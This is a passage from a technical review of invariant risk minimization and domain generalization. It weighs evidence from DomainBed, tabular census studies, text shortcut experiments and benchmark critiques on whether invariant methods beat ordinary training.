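The penalty usually helped but did not fully replace correct labels. The experiments also used the true error rates for training and correct labels for choosing between models, and a developer may have neither. Zhang and colleagues note that estimating the error rates is impossible in general without further information or assumptions. Experts could provide that information by relabeling a random sample from each group.

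A small gap can also come from a useless model. In the task of predicting which law students would pass the bar exam, the lowest gap with the penalty was 0.050. But when given a random student who passed and a random student who failed, that model scored the one who passed higher only 26% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

### A single score for invariance

Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, propose a score for how invariant a representation is. For each pair of groups $e$ and $e'$, it takes the average label in $e'$ at each value of the representation, and averages this over the inputs of $e$:

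$$q_\phi(e, e') = \mathbb{E}_{X^{e'}}\big[\, \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \phi(X^{e'})]\; \rho(X^{e'}) \,\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the density of an input in $e$ divided by its density in $e'$. If $\phi$ is invariant and the groups overlap, the result equals the base rate in $e$, which is $q_\phi(e, e)$. The score adds up the squared differences over all pairs and divides by the same sum for the untransformed input:

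$$Q_\phi = \frac{\sum_{e,e'} \big(q_\phi(e,e') - q_\phi(e,e)\big)^2}{\sum_{e,e'} \big(q_{\text{input}}(e,e') - q_{\text{input}}(e,e)\big)^2}$$

Lower scores are better, and ERM always scores 1 because it is treated as using the untransformed input. On five years of US stock data, with each year as a group, IRMv1 scored 0.168 on the training years and 0.364 on the test years. V-REx scored 0.021 and 0.135.

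These numbers are weak evidence of invariance, because of how Tang and Liu estimate the score. They replace each group's average labels with the predictions $f$ of one model shared by all groups. But for any function $f$, weighting the inputs of $e'$ by $\rho$ gives the average of $f$ over the inputs of $e$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{X^{e'}}\big[f(X^{e'})\,\rho(X^{e'})\big] = \mathbb{E}_{X^e}\big[f(X^e)\big]$$

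With enough data and correct density ratios, the estimated differences are therefore zero for every model, invariant or not. The denominator is also zero, so the estimated score is a ratio of two errors. A model whose predictions vary less tends to score lower. Tang and Liu acknowledge that a constant representation scores 0 and recommend using the score alongside accuracy. Estimating the average labels separately in each group would avoid the larger problem.

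### How often label rules differ

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) made the most extensive measurements in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, using five datasets of census and traffic records. They trained models in one place or period, tested them in another, and divided each drop in accuracy into a part due to changes in $P(x)$ and a part due to changes in $P(y \mid x)$.

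The division requires inputs that occur in both populations. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the densities in the source and the target, the method defines a shared population with density proportional to

$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}$$

which is small wherever either density is small. It then measures the drop in three steps. Moving from the source to the shared population changes only the inputs. Switching from the source's label rule to the target's changes only $P(y \mid x)$. Moving from the shared population to the target again changes only the inputs. If the populations barely overlap, the middle step describes only the few kinds of people found in both.

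| Task | Source and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to $P(y \mid x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| High income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
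| High income | Mostly young to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% |

The researchers constructed the last case to have a large change in $P(x)$ by varying the mix of ages within California. They chose the other six to illustrate a range of shifts. They also report on 169 pairs of source and target where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Changes in $P(y \mid x)$ accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of them, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%.

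Both figures are for pairs with a large drop, so we can't use them to estimate how often label rules differ between two arbitrary groups. But they suggest that when a model trained on tabular data fails badly in a new place, a change in the label rule is the more likely cause. Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute this to missing features. They expect such changes to be less common for images and text, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label, but did not measure this.

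One example supports the explanation. In the move from California to Puerto Rico, the label rules differed most for college-educated people in jobs such as management, business and education. Adding one census variable, ENG, raised accuracy in Puerto Rico from 71.4% to 79.7% and barely changed it in California (81.7% to 81.8%). The drop in accuracy between the two therefore shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1.

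Differences between demographic groups were smaller. In five common datasets, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a model on the largest group defined by sex and race and tested it on the smallest. The model made only a few more errors than the best model trained on the smallest group. They conclude that the label rules largely carry over between these groups.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with what Pfohl and colleagues found for health insurance, because the two studies used different measures. If people with the same features have a 60% chance of being insured in one group and 90% in another, the best yes-or-no prediction is "insured" for both, so a model trained on either group makes no extra errors on the other. Log loss and calibration curves would show the difference in probability. A developer may therefore be able to treat the groups alike if they need only yes-or-no predictions,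 not accurate probabilities.

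## Whether invariant methods help on real tasks

The practical test of an invariant method is whether it beats ordinary training on groups the model has never seen. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) made this comparison, and later work starts from it.

### Equal tuning on DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed from seven image datasets, including Colored MNIST, wildlife-camera photographs and PACS. For each dataset, they hid one group at a time, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They tried each method with 20 random hyperparameter settings per hidden group and repeated the whole study three times. For the first version, they trained 45,900 neural networks.

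With no data from the new group, a developer needs some rule for choosing among the 20 settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three:

- Choose the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training groups.
- Leave out each training group in turn, and choose the highest average accuracy on the groups left out.
- Choose the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test group. They call this an "oracle" and do not accept it as a valid benchmark, because a developer would not have the data.

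Their ERM models had higher average accuracy than the best published results on four datasets.

| Dataset | Best earlier result | ERM in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% |

Part of this came from a larger network than most earlier work on PACS and VLCS had used. Comparing methods within DomainBed is fairer. In the final version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested fourteen algorithms under the same conditions, and none beat ERM by more than one percentage point.

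They also remark that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the group changes the images but probably not the correct label for a given image. That is covariate shift, where ERM already aims at the right predictor, so the theory predicts roughly a tie. *OoD Bench* (2022) sorts benchmarks by which of two kinds of shift dominates them, and finds that algorithms with strengths on one kind have limitations on the other, which an average over a whole suite can hide.

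The selection rule can also work against invariant methods. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) argues that spurious correlations in the validation data mislead model selection, and that DomainBed's scores for many methods may be lower as a result. In the digit-and-colour example, selecting on validation data from the training groups would favour the colour rule, which is 85% accurate on that data, over the digit rule, which is 75% accurate.

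### Causal features and tree models on tabular data

If causal relationships are the stable ones, a model that uses only causes of the label should lose less accuracy in a new group. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tabular tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. They sorted the features by hand, using published research. For predicting diabetes, with racial groups as the domains, they counted 4 of the 25 features as causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. A wider set of 17 "arguably causal" features also included some that diabetes might affect, such as obesity. High blood pressure and heart disease were among the 6 anticausal features.

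Each method used whichever of 50 settings had the highest validation accuracy in the training groups. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were more accurate than models with only causal features, both in the training groups and in new ones. Their accuracy also dropped no more between training groups and new groups than that of the causal models, within the margin of error. Adding anticausal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new groups. Eight tasks had enough training groups to use IRM and V-REx, which typically did about as well as standard models trained on the causal or arguably causal features.

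Nastl and Hardt say that this doesn't contradict the theory. The guarantee for causal features concerns the worst case over arbitrarily large changes to the features, and requires the data to include all the label's direct causes. In their synthetic experiments, causal features predicted better only after a strong shift. For predicting deaths in hospital, their strict selection kept only 5 of 7,491 features, so it can hardly have included every cause. The study is therefore better evidence about what a developer can achieve with real records than about how a model with all the true causes would perform.

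Gardner and colleagues compared methods for the other goal, doing well in every group seen in training. They tried more than 340,000 configurations of 17 kinds of model on eight tabular datasets, each with four groups. Ensembles of decision trees, trained only for low average loss, matched or beat the robust and fairness-enhancing methods on overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the disparity between groups. On three of the four largest datasets, the tree method XGBoost had significantly higher worst-group accuracy than group DRO. Another method had higher worst-group accuracy than the trees in only two cases, and neither difference was statistically significant.

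The robust methods all used neural networks because their losses require gradients, which trees don't provide. The result is a reason to prefer trees on such data but does not isolate the effect of the training objective. IRM was not one of the methods tested.

### Toxic comments with a reversed correlation

IRM does better when researchers design the test so that a spurious correlation reverses. Adragna, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, built such a test from comments on news sites. Half of the comments in each environment were toxic, and half were about a particular demographic identity. Predicting toxicity from whether a comment was about that identity would give the wrong label for 20% of the comments in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% at test time. They turned each comment into a list of numbers with a pre-trained language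 model, then trained logistic regression on those numbers with either ERM or IRMv1.

| Identity | ERM, training environments | IRM, training environments | ERM, reversed | IRM, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslim | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

IRM helped slightly for three of the four identities. Adragna and colleagues estimate that a model that made no use of identity could reach about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

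The environments differ only in how often identity and toxicity go together, so we can interpolate between the columns. For comments about Black people, IRM overtakes ERM once identity predicts the wrong label in about 39% of comments. At 50%, where identity and toxicity are unrelated, IRM would be right about 70% of the time and ERM about 68%.

Adragna and colleagues also found that IRM was using comment length. Length predicted toxicity equally well in both training environments, so it passed the test for invariance, but it isn't what makes a comment toxic. The relation between the two could be different on another forum.

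*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports a similar pattern on medical data. Methods designed to generalize to new groups beat ERM significantly only when the researchers made the spurious correlation so extreme that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance after it flipped. Even then, these methods did far worse than an ERM model trained without the added correlation.

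### Three kinds of shortcut in text

The most detailed recent test of IRM on text is by Grunenwald and colleagues. Their film-plot experiment, described earlier, is one of nine, which combine three datasets with three ways for a shortcut to arise:

- The label produces the shortcut. An inserted word matches the label 70% of the time in one training group and 90% in the other, and never at test time.
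- A hidden common cause affects both the label and an inserted word. The word reflects that cause 99% and 90% of the time in training, and always shows the opposite at test time.
- Selection creates the shortcut. Some feature of the text agrees with the label in 70% and 90% of the selected training examples, and in none of the test examples.

DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, was kept fixed, and only a linear layer on top of it was trained. The table gives test accuracy with ERM and then with IRM.

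| Source of the shortcut | Helpfulness of book reviews | Topic of news articles | Genre of films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

On data like the training data, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ERM. Its advantage at test time tended to be larger when the two training groups differed more, and that advantage disappears when the groups are identical.

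Two details weaken these results. Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty weight by its accuracy on reversed data, which is the oracle rule that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject, though the exact weight usually mattered little. The tuning results also conflict with the middle row of the table. In the tuning runs, averaged over different shortcut strengths, ERM beat IRM for the common-cause shortcut on all three datasets, at every level of label noise and every penalty weight. For news articles with a fifth of the labels flipped, ERM scored 81.4% and IRM 77.0%. Grunenwald and colleagues still describe IRM as consistently better. The evidence is stronger for the other two kinds of shortcut.

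They then used naturally occurring correlations in Bias in Bios, a set of 397,000 biographies labelled with profession and gender. For ten pairs of professions, they resampled the data so that gender matched the typical gender of the profession 99% of the time in one training group and 80% in the other, and reversed the association at test time. Average accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRM. The gain was larger for similar professions, where the text has fewer other clues. For attorneys and paralegals, though, IRM raised accuracy only from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

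Removing a shortcut did more harm when the shortcut had meaning of its own. In film reviews with actors' names inserted, "Morgan Freeman" usually appeared in positive reviews and "Adam Sandler" in negative ones.

| Method | Name fits the verdict | No name inserted | Name misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.0% | 75.9% | 57.4% |
| IRM, penalty weight 100 | 72.6% | 71.6% | 67.1% |

By these figures, IRM is more accurate than ERM only if the name is misleading in more than about 60% of the reviews that contain one. With a penalty weight of 10, IRM's overall accuracy was almost the same as ERM's (74.5% against 73.9%), and the model still relied heavily on the names.

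When developers know where a shortcut comes from, a simpler remedy may work as well as invariant methods. Tan and colleagues compared 19 algorithms, including IRM, on text from several sources, where the correlation between source and label changes after training. Removing that correlation from the training data remained a strong baseline.

### Whether average scores hide the failures

On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on new groups. Researchers call this "accuracy on the line", and some take it as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice.

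Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, blame the benchmarks instead. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still show accuracy on the line, which suggests that those datasets don't test for this reliance.

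Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the problem using X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and a model learned to rely on the tube. Suppose a benchmark tests this model at a second hospital where most X-rays also come from treated patients. The tube still predicts the label there, so the model scores well, although it would miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. *Spawrious* (2023) makes a similar point about the satellite images in WILDS. The test images come from later years, but they do not reverse the correlations a model could have learned.

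Salaudeen and colleagues searched the existing test sets for failures, using the method described earlier for chest X-rays and PACS. For each of the other datasets, the table gives the largest subset they found on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.3 or lower).

| Test set | Size of subset | Approximate share of test set |
|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 25,000 | 50% |
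| Tumour slides, one unseen hospital | 60,000 | 40% |
| VLCS | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, another unseen hospital | 35,000 | 25% |
| Wildlife cameras | 1,500 | 25% |

These are not simply the hardest examples, since the correlation was near zero on the examples that models got wrong most often. For chest X-rays, the pattern was weaker but still present when the search and the check used models from different architecture families.

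Salaudeen and colleagues mention the opposing view that a correlation should not count as spurious if it holds in aggregate. The right view depends on the goal. A developer who cares only about average accuracy at a new hospital gains from a feature that helps most patients there, but a developer who wants the model to work for every kind of patient does not. The search also identifies examples rather than features, and its models differed in architecture, pre-training and settings, so it doesn't show whether IRM would do better than ERM on these subsets.

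### Large pre-trained models

Pre-training on web data has raised scores on these benchmarks but made the scores harder to interpret. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* examines whether the gains come from better methods for adapting pre-trained models to several groups, or just from better pre-trained models. It splits the test images by how well the pre-trained model matched them to the right label before adaptation. On well-matched images, existing methods did extremely well, sometimes better than a model trained on the test group itself. On the rest, every method did poorly, and the newest did no better than older ones.

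The model may also have already seen examples from a supposedly new group. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* warns that web-scale datasets cover so many image styles that they may include the test domains, and builds training sets that exclude particular styles. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) raises the same concern about ordinary pre-trained networks. It recommends starting from self-supervised models, which learn without labels, and testing each trained model on several new groups.

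Salaudeen and colleagues used their subsets to test models that connect images and text, without training the models further. Among these models, those that did better on the familiar groups also did better on the subsets, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. They caution against reading this as robustness, because the models had either trained on neither set or already seen both on the web. Large models can still rely on misleading cues, as OpenAI's o3 did in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*.

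### Why the gains are often small

IRMv1 roughly ties with ERM on DomainBed and beats it in most of the tests that reverse a correlation. For photographs, the best-supported explanation for the tie is that the benchmarks contain spurious features that raise accuracy, or few that lower it. But in their text experiments, Adragna and Grunenwald and their colleagues also made the task easier by varying one known shortcut, building groups that differed in it, and training only a linear layer.

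Having too few groups could also matter. PACS, VLCS and the wildlife-camera dataset each have four groups in DomainBed, which leaves three for training. The linear theorem in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* implies that three groups are enough to rule out two spurious dimensions, and photographs from different cameras probably vary in many more. The groups also have to differ in the right way. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a study of MNLI in which IRM helped little when the groups were genres of text, and more when the researchers built groups that differed in a known bias. None of the comparisons in this section varied only the number of groups, so a shortage of groups is a plausible but untested explanation.

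Optimisation is probably part of the problem for large networks. DomainBed trained whole networks, not just a last layer, and a network that fits its training data almost perfectly has almost no IRMv1 penalty, so IRM may have had little effect. But optimisation can't be the only problem, because on toxic comments IRM fell 17 to 23 percentage points short of the estimated 80% even with logistic regression.

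A false assumption is a better explanation for tabular data. Census and hospital records leave out many causes of the label, and in the earlier measurements, changes in $P(y \mid x)$ accounted for most of the large drops in accuracy. If the missing causes differ between groups, there may be no informative invariant representation for IRM to find, even with more groups and better optimisation. Recording more features might help in that case, but better benchmarks would not.

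### Keeping unstable features and adapting them

Invariant methods discard a feature if its relation to the label changes between groups, even if that relation is strong in every group. Eastwood and colleagues argued in 2023 for keeping such features and adapting how the model uses them in each new group. This can work without labels from the new group, because a stable feature can take the place of those labels.

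In the digit-and-colour example, the digit is wrong 25% of the time everywhere. If the colour is wrong with an unknown probability $b$ in a new group, and the two errors are independent given the label, digit and colour disagree with probability

$$d = 0.25(1 - b) + 0.75\,b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = \frac{d - 0.25}{0.5}$$

A developer can measure $d$ by counting disagreements in unlabelled images. In the group with reversed colours, digit and colour disagree 70% of the time, which gives $b = 0.9$. A model that predicts the opposite of what the colour indicates will then be right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for a model that uses only the digit and 10% for one that keeps the colour rule from training. With 100 unlabelled images, the estimate of $b$ has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so a few hundred would be safer.

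The method depends on the errors being independent. Suppose that in a new group the colour follows the shape of the digit 70% of the time, whatever the label is. Digit and colour then disagree in 30% of images, so the formula gives $b = 0.1$, but the colour is actually wrong 40% of the time. A model based on this estimate would predict from the colour and be right 60% of the time, less often than if it used the digit alone.

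Adaptation still needs an invariant feature. If the digit's error rate rose to 40% in the group with reversed colours, the formula would give $b = 0.66$ instead of 0.9. The model would go back to predicting from the digit and be right 60% of the time, whereas predicting from the reversed colour would be right 90% of the time.

Some evidence from real data suggests that adapting works. Sun and colleagues' method, described earlier, adapts to unlabelled examples in this way and outperformed both ERM and invariant methods. In Nastl and Hardt's tabular tasks, anticausal features improved accuracy in new groups even without adaptation, so discarding them would have reduced accuracy there.
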